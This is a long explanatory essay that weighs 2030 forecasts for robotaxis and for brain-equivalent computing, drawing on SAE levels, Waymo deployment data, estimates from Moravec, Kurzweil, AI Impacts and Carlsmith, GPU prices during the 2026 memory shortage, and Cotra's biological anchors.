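# Are 2030 Forecasts for Self-Driving Cars and Human-Level Computing Too Pessimistic?

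## What is forecast for 2030, and what would count as too pessimistic

In *Where to next?*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, industry experts expect robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver or safety monitor aboard, to operate at a large scale worldwide in 2030. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a $1,000 personal computer would match the human brain in computing power by 2030. Either forecast is too pessimistic if its date is later than the evidence supports, whether or not the event would be welcome.

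The claim that 2030 forecasts are too pessimistic is hard to judge without knowing which event each one predicts. "Self-driving car" can mean a shuttle on a fenced track or a car that can go anywhere a person could drive it. "Human-level computing" can mean a processor speed or a machine that can do a human job. These events may be decades apart.

### Levels, operating domains and remote assistance

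Most people in the industry describe driving automation using the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the driver still has to watch the road and step in when needed. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is running, including watching the road. A Level 3 system may hand control back at a few seconds' notice, so a person has to stay ready. A Level 4 system needs no standby driver because it brings the car to a safe stop itself if a part fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system does the same without limits on place, weather or time of day.

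Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* sorts trips more plainly, by what the person aboard must do. On some trips, to keep the trip safe, a person has to drive when prompted, as in Level 3. On others, the person has to drive only to reach the destination, as with a Level 4 feature that works on motorways and stops working at the exit.

A system's operating domain is the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The level number is not a measure of how wide the domain is. Level 4 airport shuttles have run for decades on fixed courses with barriers on both sides, and they are much easier to build than a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2030" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies a domain.

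A Waymo trip in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026 is a useful example because it went slightly wrong. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, served 140 square miles of the city that month, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The street had two lanes each way, no divider and a 35 mph limit. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that the sky was clear and the road dry. Conditions like these define an operating domain, and none of them was unusual.

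A school bus had stopped on the far side of the road with its stop arms out, and a Waymo car stopped too. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's software then sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Six vehicles in all passed it, and nobody crashed.

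The agent in Michigan never drove the car. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives a driverless car when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The system still does the driving. An agent might draw a path around unannounced roadworks, or look through the cameras and see that a large object in the lane is an empty bag. In another NTSB case, after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. If a person brakes and steers over a radio link, that is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation. A system that needs a remote person to take over when it fails, even occasionally, is Level 3.

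A robotaxi can be driverless and still depend on paid staff, which affects the cost of a ride. The Austin mistake did not change the car's level, because SAE assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intent. SAE also says that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, so nobody can settle a forecast by measuring one. Anyone with the data can, however, check a forecast about the number of rides or cities.

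### Units of computing

Older forecasts of computing measure speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one small step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that robotics researchers' computers still ran at about 1 MIPS in the mid-1980s. His later figure for the human brain is 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

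The usual unit now is FLOP/s, which counts only arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A teraflop is a trillion of these operations per second. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* warns that MIPS and FLOP/s are not directly comparable, and gives only a rough conversion based on how real computers score on both. A chip's FLOP/s also depends on how many digits each number has, since chips process short numbers faster than long ones. A twofold difference between a figure in MIPS and one in FLOP/s probably means nothing, but a thousandfold difference is meaningful.

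Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) gives the example of the 4090 graphics card, released in 2022. The card performs about 80 teraflops on short (16-bit) numbers and cost $2,000 to $4,000 at the time of the review, which works out to 20 to 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

### Seven milestones

A milestone is the stated event that a forecast dates. Four of them concern driving:

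1. a driverless ride on public roads, with no one at the wheel;
2. a paid driverless service in some cities;
3. driverless cars carrying a large share of trips;
4. Level 5.

The other three concern computing:

5. brain-equivalent speed at any price;
6. the same speed at a low price, such as $1,000;
7. machines that do what people do.

Paid driverless rides already exist. As of September 2, 2026, Waymo had just opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). McKinsey counts more than 450,000 commercial rides a week in the United States and more than 250,000 in China. Anyone who forecast that the first paid city services would arrive in 2030 was therefore too pessimistic.

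Waymo still provides only a small share of trips in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month in the state. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or one for every 765 of the state's roughly 39 million people.

Whether 2030 is too late for this milestone depends partly on what "large" means, and McKinsey attaches no number of cars, cities or trips to "large scale". BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by another consulting firm with the World Economic Forum, forecasts that robotaxis will operate in large numbers in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, and that only about 4% of new personal cars sold by then will have Level 4 features. Robotaxis could be common in sixty cities and still carry a tiny fraction of the world's trips.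 A forecast that could be checked would be more like "robotaxis carry 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030". Even that could come true while most Americans still drove themselves, because ride-hailing is a small part of travel.

Level 5 is stricter, but it allows some exceptions. Under SAE International's standard, a Level 5 car may pull over in a white-out or at a flooded road, because a typical human driver couldn't continue either. It may also be limited to one country for legal or business reasons. When the 2021 edition of the standard came out, The Robot Report noted that no company had reached Level 5 and that many observers thought it might be decades away. That judgment is old for a fast-moving field, but BCG also calls full autonomy "a long way off".

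A robotaxi company does not need Level 5. It can add one city after another, each with its own limits, and might end up serving most urban trips without ever offering one on a mountain road in snow. People who cannot drive at all do need Level 5 because, as SAE points out, nothing less would give them the same freedom of movement that a driver has. Fast growth in city rides is therefore good evidence about robotaxis' share of trips but rather weak evidence about Level 5. Someone can consistently think that a 2030 forecast is too pessimistic about the share of trips and too optimistic about Level 5.

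Human-level computing also has separate milestones that can be reached at different times. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations a second and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010. Several had done so by the early 2000s. Moravec writes that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. By his own estimate, brain-equivalent speed was available at a high price about six years earlier than he expected.

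Whether the low-price forecast was too pessimistic depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. Moravec's original estimate of ten trillion operations a second, for $1,000, works out to 10 billion per dollar, and the 4090 card delivers two to four times that. The whole card costs more than $1,000, but *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* argues that it may cost less than that in 1988 dollars. By this estimate, 2030 was at least five years too late. Moravec later raised his estimate to 100 trillion, and the same card falls short of that target by a factor of 2.5 to 5 (treating an instruction and a FLOP as equal, which is crude). Other estimates are far higher, including one by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, cited in Grace (2015), that simulating the brain's individual spiking neurons would take 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. At $1,000, the card falls short of that by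 a factor of 25,000 to 50,000.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec describes machine calculation as improving a thousandfold every twenty years. If that pace held, closing a gap of a factor of five would take under five years, and closing a gap of a factor of 50,000 would take a little over thirty. The price in the forecast also matters, because a tenfold difference in price equals nearly seven years of improvement at the same pace. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, remembers the 1988 forecast as being about $10,000 computers.

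Moravec mostly gave a later date for machines that can do what people do than for hardware that matches the brain. *The Universal Robot* predicts that computers will match the brain in less than fifty years, discusses where the software would come from, and puts robots that could replace people in every essential task at 2050 or after. *Rise of the Robots* also gives 2050 as the date by which robot brains start to rival human intelligence. But Moravec did not always keep the two forecasts separate. The 1998 preface describes the older forecast as "humanlike performance" on a personal computer in forty years, which sounds like ability and not just speed, and readers still disagree about what he meant. His 2050 date may be much too late, but showing that would take evidence about what machines do, not just the price of a graphics card.

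### Median forecasts

Many forecasters give a single year when they have a range of years in mind. That year is often a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after it. For a panel, the median is the middle of the members' answers, and half of those answers may be far from it. Forecasts of dates also tend to have a long tail on the late side, because an event can be delayed by fifty years but cannot happen before today. The single most likely year is then earlier than the median.

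Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 2030 for robotaxis carrying 20% of US ride-hailing trips, with a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2028. If it does happen in 2028, that does not refute the forecast, because events with a one-in-four chance happen often. A single outcome, whether early or late, can refute a forecast only if the forecast gave a probability of zero or one.

One outcome can still favor one forecaster over another. If one forecaster gave a 25% chance of success by 2028 and a rival gave 75%, success should shift a neutral observer's odds toward the rival by a factor of three. Showing that a forecaster's medians are biased takes many forecasts. If the medians are sound and twenty events are unrelated, about ten should happen before their median dates, and fifteen or more would do so by chance only about one time in fifty. Forecasts about driving are related, however,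 because one new law or one bad crash could move the dates for robotaxis, trucks and private cars together. Twenty such forecasts are therefore a weaker test than twenty unrelated ones.

Neither 2030 forecast gives a range of dates. McKinsey reports a single year, 2030, which was 2029 in its previous survey. Moravec extrapolated from past computing prices to find when computers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power if the past rate of improvement continued. He gave no probability for his date, so the way to test it is to check that rate and his estimate for the brain.

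## Extrapolating the price of computing to the level of the brain

Forecasting when a cheap computer will match the brain requires four numbers: how fast the brain computes, how much a buyer will pay, how much computing speed a dollar buys now, and how quickly that amount grows. An error in any of the first three shifts the date by a fixed number of doubling times, but an error in the growth rate shifts it more the further away the date is.

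### From a retina to a brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina fairly well, and roboticists have written programs that do a similar job. It sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs roughly 100 instructions to compute each signal once, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS.

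This extrapolation depends on Moravec's assumption that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina. The ratio of the brain's size to the retina's is also imprecise. The 1998 paper describes a retina half a millimeter thick and less than a square centimeter in area, and a full square centimeter would give a ratio of 30,000. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec counts only the thin layer that processes the image, which weighs 0.02 grams, and gets 75,000. But the exact ratio hardly matters, because a factor of three shifts the forecast by only about three years.

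Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to examine chess positions as fast as Deep Blue did. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, so the two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec calls this plausible, but the check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too.

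Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain allows only about 1,000 instructions a second for each of its 100 billion neurons. He concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, without copying each one. This is the main reason his figure is so far below Sandberg and Bostrom's 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

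Moravec also made a less-quoted estimate of the brain's memory. He assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), which gives 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and Moravec took it as a good sign that the brain seemed to have the same ratio.

### Moravec's dates

Moravec's 1998 target was ten times higher than his 1988 one, but the date was slightly earlier. He now expected the hardware to be in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers "before 2030". The price was still $1,000, because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans.

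The date moved earlier because computers seemed to be improving faster. According to Moravec, their speed had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A typical AI or robotics program had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes nearly 18 doublings, which would end in about 2016 at one a year, 2024 at one every 18 months and 2033 at one every two years. The forecast therefore allowed for some slowing, but not to one doubling every two years.

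Moravec soon lengthened the forecast. In a 1999 article, Moravec gave "30 or 40 years" to close the gap, or until about 2029 to 2039. The gap was then a factor of a million, or twenty doublings, so this allowed 18 to 24 months for each doubling, even though Moravec wrote in the same article that computer power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s. Grace notes that by 2009 Moravec was giving 20 or 30 years, and reads this as a lengthening of the forecast, but that figure comes from a 2008 version of the 1999 article and implies nearly the same dates, about 2028 to 2038.

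Grace knew of no evidence that progress had slowed, but the two versions of Moravec's article contain a little. In 1999 Moravec's example laptop was an Apple iBook, which cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS. In the 2008 version, he replaces it with a MacBook that cost $1,099 and ran at about 10,000 MIPS. Speed per dollar rose nearly thirtyfold in about nine years, or one doubling every 22 months. Two laptops are a small sample, but they fit the cautious forecast better than the 1998 one.

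### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and gets 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil still expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2023, and one cent to buy it by around 2037. (Elsewhere the same essay says that personal computers will get there by around 2020.)

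Kurzweil could combine a much harder target with an earlier date because he expected the growth rate itself to keep growing. He had plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years at first, then every two, then every year. His explanation was that better computers help engineers to design the next ones, while the world spends more and more on computing. The appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives a formula fitted to the data:

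calculations per second for $1,000 = 10<sup>x</sup>, where x = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

For 2023, x is almost exactly 16. The appendix also lowers the estimate for the brain to 10<sup>16</sup> but keeps the date of 2023, because on a curve this steep a factor of two shifts the date by less than a year. A detailed simulation of every neuron would require 10<sup>19</sup>.

The curve also includes a large discount. From 2000 on, Kurzweil assumed that computers would mostly do the simple arithmetic that neural networks need, and that this would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculation. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that the discount was equivalent to about six years of progress.

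### The AI Impacts formula

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) does the calculation in one line, which makes it easy to see how the answer depends on the inputs:

T = log<sub>R</sub>(H/C)

T is the number of years until hardware is as cheap as a brain. H is the speed per dollar at which that happens, C is the current speed per dollar, and R is the factor by which speed per dollar grows each year. If H is eight times C and speed per dollar doubles every year, R is 2 and T is three years. If C is greater than H, T is negative and the date is in the past.

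To estimate H, AI Impacts put the brain's speed at between 1 and 34 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, inferred from an estimate of how fast the brain moves messages around. It then divided by $2.6 million, the price at which it thought a computer would compete with a person, to get 4 to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. For C it used 0.3 to 30 billion, the range for cheap hardware in 2017. AI Impacts was therefore less sure what a dollar bought at the time (a hundredfold range) than how fast the brain is (a 34-fold range). For R it used 1.16 to 1.78. The low value reflects recent years, when hardware took 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper, and the high value reflects the longer-term trend, in which this took about four years.

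The published range is −14 to 41 years, or about 2003 to 2058. The early end combines the lowest H with the highest C, and the late end combines the highest H with the lowest C. Both ends use the slow growth rate of 1.16. Slow growth makes the late end later, but it also makes the early end earlier, because if hardware has already passed the target, it did so longer ago.

With R at 1.78, the same H and C give −3.5 to 10.5 years, or from about 2013 to 2028. The range shrinks from 55 years to 14, and all of it is before 2030. Most of the width of the "−14 to 41 years" range therefore comes from pairing every case with the slowest growth, not from ignorance about the brain.

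AI Impacts also ran the calculation with a probability distribution for each input, which gave a range of −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 years with a much wider set of brain estimates. From these ranges it judged that there was a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed in 2017, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

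### A thousand dollars or a worker's wages

AI Impacts got $2.6 million by assuming that a person costs about $100 an hour and that a computer lasts about three years. Three years is 26,280 hours, so the figure is for a machine that works day and night. If it worked only a 40-hour week, it would be worth about $620,000.

Moravec's price was $1,000, which is 2,600 times lower. That is a little over 11 doublings, or about 23 years at one doubling every two years. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the brain estimate, today's prices and the growth rate, and still give dates 23 years apart. Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's own brain estimate became cheaper than a $100-an-hour human in about 2009, whereas Moravec expected it to reach his price in the 2020s.

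Grace found Moravec's threshold hard to understand. A $1,000 "brain" that did useful work for 40 hours a week over a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, and an employer would pay hundreds of times more than that. A $1,000 threshold seems far too strict for judging when such a machine makes economic sense, but it is reasonable for judging when an ordinary household could buy one. The 2030 forecast is about a personal computer, so $1,000 is the right price for judging it, but a company deciding whether to automate a job has no reason to wait for the price to fall that far.

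### What a dollar buys now

The most careful estimate of the brain's computing power probably comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals between neurons and the changes that come with learning, in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. This gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given suitable software. Moravec's figure is near the bottom of the range and Kurzweil's is in the upper half.

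Price-performance has grown more slowly than either of them hoped in the 1990s and early 2000s. The research group Epoch AI found that, in its historical data, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Growth has been faster recently. A newer Epoch AI analysis found that AI chips' performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (margin of error 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives this rate. In the AI Impacts formula, 49% a year gives a range of dates from about 2012 to 2032.

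Price-performance grew unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But a comparison over a longer period gives much the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so it offers 37 times the performance per dollar, or about five doublings in nine years.

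These comparisons are fair only if the calculations use numbers of the same length. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so that switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise the chip's measured performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) instead counts only 32-bit arithmetic. This is the closest match for Moravec's forecast, because his example of one instruction was adding two 10-digit numbers, each of which takes about 33 bits.

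The RTX 5080 suits the test because it went on sale at $999, almost exactly Moravec's price. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080* page lists 10,752 cores running at up to 2.62 billion cycles a second. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, so the card's peak is about 56 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Nvidia also advertises 1,801 trillion "AI" operations a second, but those operations use much shorter numbers.

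In late November 2026 the card cost $2,250 in the United States, even on sale, according to TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026). The table shows the cost of reaching each estimate of the brain's computing power with these cards, at the launch price and at the November price. It leaves out the rest of the computer and assumes that the cards together reach the sum of their peak speeds, so real costs would be higher.

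| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | At $999 a card | At $2,250 a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as converted by Grace | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | $530 | $1,200 |
| Moravec, one instruction = one FLOP | 10<sup>14</sup> | $1,800 | $4,000 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | $18,000 | $40,000 |
| AI Impacts, low end | 10<sup>16</sup> | $180,000 | $400,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | $350,000 | $800,000 |
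| Carlsmith, top of the range | 10<sup>17</sup> | $1.8 million | $4 million |
| AI Impacts, high end | 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | $6 million | $14 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | $18 million | $40 million |

At either price, $2.6 million now buys more computing than every estimate for the brain up to Kurzweil's, and at the launch price it buys more than the top of Carlsmith's range. For anyone willing to pay a worker's wages for the hardware, a 2030 forecast for reaching Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> is much too pessimistic. Based on AI Impacts' range of prices, hardware had reached that point by 2017 or was very close.

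The result is much less clear at $1,000. If Grace's conversion from MIPS is right, the card met Moravec's 1998 target at its launch price but falls slightly short at the current price. If an instruction counts as a full FLOP, the card misses the target at both prices. However, US prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is now worth about $2,000. With that adjustment, the card meets the target at both prices under Grace's conversion, but only at the launch price if an instruction counts as a full FLOP. The date Moravec forecast in 1998 seems about right, which is unusual for a forecast made nearly thirty years ahead.

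The harder version would still cost $4,000 at the November price. Reducing that to $1,000 would take two more doublings, which would happen by 2030 or 2031 at the rates Epoch AI measured. Reaching Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> at that price would take more than five doublings, which would last until about 2036 to 2040. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate and insists on a $1,000 computer should therefore consider 2030 too optimistic.

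Kurzweil's 2023 date was certainly too optimistic. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1,000 worth of RTX 5080s at the launch price falls short of his 2001 target by a factor of about 350. Kurzweil expected cheap neural-network arithmetic, so the card's advertised "AI" speed is a more generous measure. That speed is 32 times the 32-bit one, but it still falls short by a factor of 11. The early date depended on the growth rate continuing to increase, which it did not.

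Memory is even further behind. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 1/6,000 of the 100 terabytes in Moravec's estimate. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* puts the price of that much disk storage at $300 to $3,000, but a disk is far slower than the memory on a graphics card. The same page estimates that hardware to move messages as fast as the brain does would cost $200 million to $7 billion. A price based on arithmetic alone may therefore be much too low for a machine that also needs the brain's memory and communication, and such a machine might still not be able to think.

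### The memory shortage of 2026

Most of the difference between the two price columns appeared within a year. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that $1,000 still bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025. A rise from $999 to $2,250 cancels a little more than one doubling, or two to three years of normal progress. The United States is an extreme case. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) cites October data showing that the card's average price worldwide was 77% above the recommended price, and names the cost of memory as the main cause.

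AI data centers are buying the memory chips that phones, computers and graphics cards also need. As Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports, the market research firm IDC estimates that long contracts and AI orders take up about half of the available production capacity. Average prices rose in the second quarter of 2026 by 47% for DRAM, the working memory of a computer, and by 63% for the flash chips that store files. IDC expects these changes:

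| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average smartphone price | up 28.7%, to $586 | up 16.5%, to $682 |
| Smartphones shipped | down 14%, to 1.09 billion | down 12.6%, to 953 million |
| PCs shipped | down 13.9%, to 255 million | down 11.2%, to 227 million |

It also expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027 and fall only 2.3% in 2028, which would leave them above their 2025 level.

The rise in the average phone price exaggerates how much more a given phone costs. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, and the average rises when the cheapest models disappear, as an IDC director explains in Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). Other forecasters are less pessimistic than IDC. Counterpoint Research expects phone shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half the decline IDC expects.

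IDC underestimated the size of this rise. A year earlier, *PC and smartphone prices could jump as much as 8%* (Kundu, 2025) reported that IDC's pessimistic case for 2026 was a 6% to 8% rise in phone prices. The actual rise looks likely to be more than three times that. If specialists can miss by so much over one year, we should not expect a smooth curve to correctly predict the year, around 2030, when brain-level computing reaches a consumer price. An error of two or three years is small for Moravec's 1988 forecast but large for someone asking in late 2026 whether 2030 is too late.

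Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year does not capture the shortage. Its data end in 2025 and use a single price for most chips, so later price increases would not show up. The figure also measures what data centers buy, and their purchases leave less for households. In Kurzweil's model, more spending on computing leads to faster improvement for everyone. That may yet happen as memory makers build new factories, but so far the spending has made home computers more expensive.

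Prices may already be starting to fall. At the end of November, Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) found Nvidia's top card selling in Germany for 10% to 19% less than its peak of the previous two weeks, and the lowest RTX 5080 prices were falling too. However, IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and thinks AI and server makers will get the new capacity first. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026) reports that some large cloud companies have secured their supplies through 2030 and 2031. Households may therefore still be competing with them for memory in the year for which Moravec predicted a $1,000 computer as powerful as the human brain.

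## The argument that ability follows computing power

A $1,000 computer as fast as a brain is of little use until somebody can program it to do what a brain does. Moravec expected the programs to follow the hardware. He argued in his 1998 paper, the one with the retina estimate, that AI tends to improve at the same pace as its researchers' computers.

### Moravec's ladder

The main evidence was thirty years of work on computer vision, which Moravec arranged by the speed each task seemed to need:

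| Speed | What a vision program could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | track a white line or spot on a mottled background | simple line followers |
| 10 MIPS | follow a complex gray patch | smart bombs, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | follow a road | long trips by the robot vehicle Navlab |
| 1,000 MIPS | sense the rough shape of the space around it | Moravec's own stereo-vision programs |
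| 10,000 MIPS | find objects in clutter | robots that pick parts out of a bin |

The highest figure, 10,000 MIPS for bin-picking, was partly an extrapolation. The bin-picking programs ran at about 10 MIPS and took an hour or so, which is the same amount of computation as 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS. A slow computer could do the task, but too slowly to be useful.

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI researchers had never had the faster machines, in reply to the obvious objection that AI had made little progress since 1960 although computers had become vastly faster. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories bought cheaper ones instead. They went from machines costing a few million dollars in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the mid-1980s, and still had about 1 MIPS. The power available to a single program began to grow quickly only after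 1990, and by 1998 programs were reading print, recognizing speech and driving across country.

Chess is Moravec's best case because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines throughout. Between 1956 and 1997, the programs' rating rose from 800, a beginner's level, to over 2700, while the number of positions they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Moravec also credits "a handful of good ideas" for the improvement. But chess favors his argument, since examining more positions reliably improves a program's play, and few jobs benefit so reliably from examining more possibilities.

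Moravec's forecast from this history depends on four premises. The estimate of the brain's speed has to be roughly right. Programmers have to write software about as efficient as the brain's. AI researchers have to get the hardware, which is why the forecast was about cheap computers rather than the supercomputers used for physics. Finally, they have to find the right programs soon after the hardware arrives. The ladder gives little support to this last premise because it matches tasks to computing speeds but omits how many years of programming each task took.

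People wrote the 1-MIPS programs by hand, but those above 100 MIPS increasingly learned from examples. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into each machine.

### Cotra's estimate of training

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the cost of this training. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra measured the computing needed for training in FLOP, the total number of operations, rather than FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train.

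*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes the method. Cotra started from Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10<sup>16</sup> because she expected engineers to do somewhat worse than evolution. From existing neural networks, she inferred how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a network of that speed would have and how much data it would need to set them.

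Cotra then had to guess the "horizon", which is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for running a company. She considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), so this guess alone could change her estimate by a factor of a billion.

She also tried comparisons with a human childhood, the human genome and the whole of evolution. For evolution, she multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>20</sup> animals and 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP/s per animal, treating every animal as a nematode worm. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives her median for each of these "anchors":

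| Anchor | Training needed, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 65% for the three networks together |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
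| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the chance that all of these were much too low.

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the computing needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. From these assumptions, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100.

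### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this was the wrong way to forecast a date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable than comparing their energy only because we know less about how either one uses computation.

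Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they would need given that knowledge. The hardware required falls as knowledge grows, and AGI arrives when the rising supply of hardware meets that requirement. Only the supply can be graphed neatly, and nobody can plot the requirement. He adds that if the computing power evolution used were a good guide to how much we need, supercomputers should already have been better at matching the sight and agility of spiders.

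This does not mean that AGI is far off. Yudkowsky expected it sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would look for methods that needed less computing power than the one she had based her estimate on.

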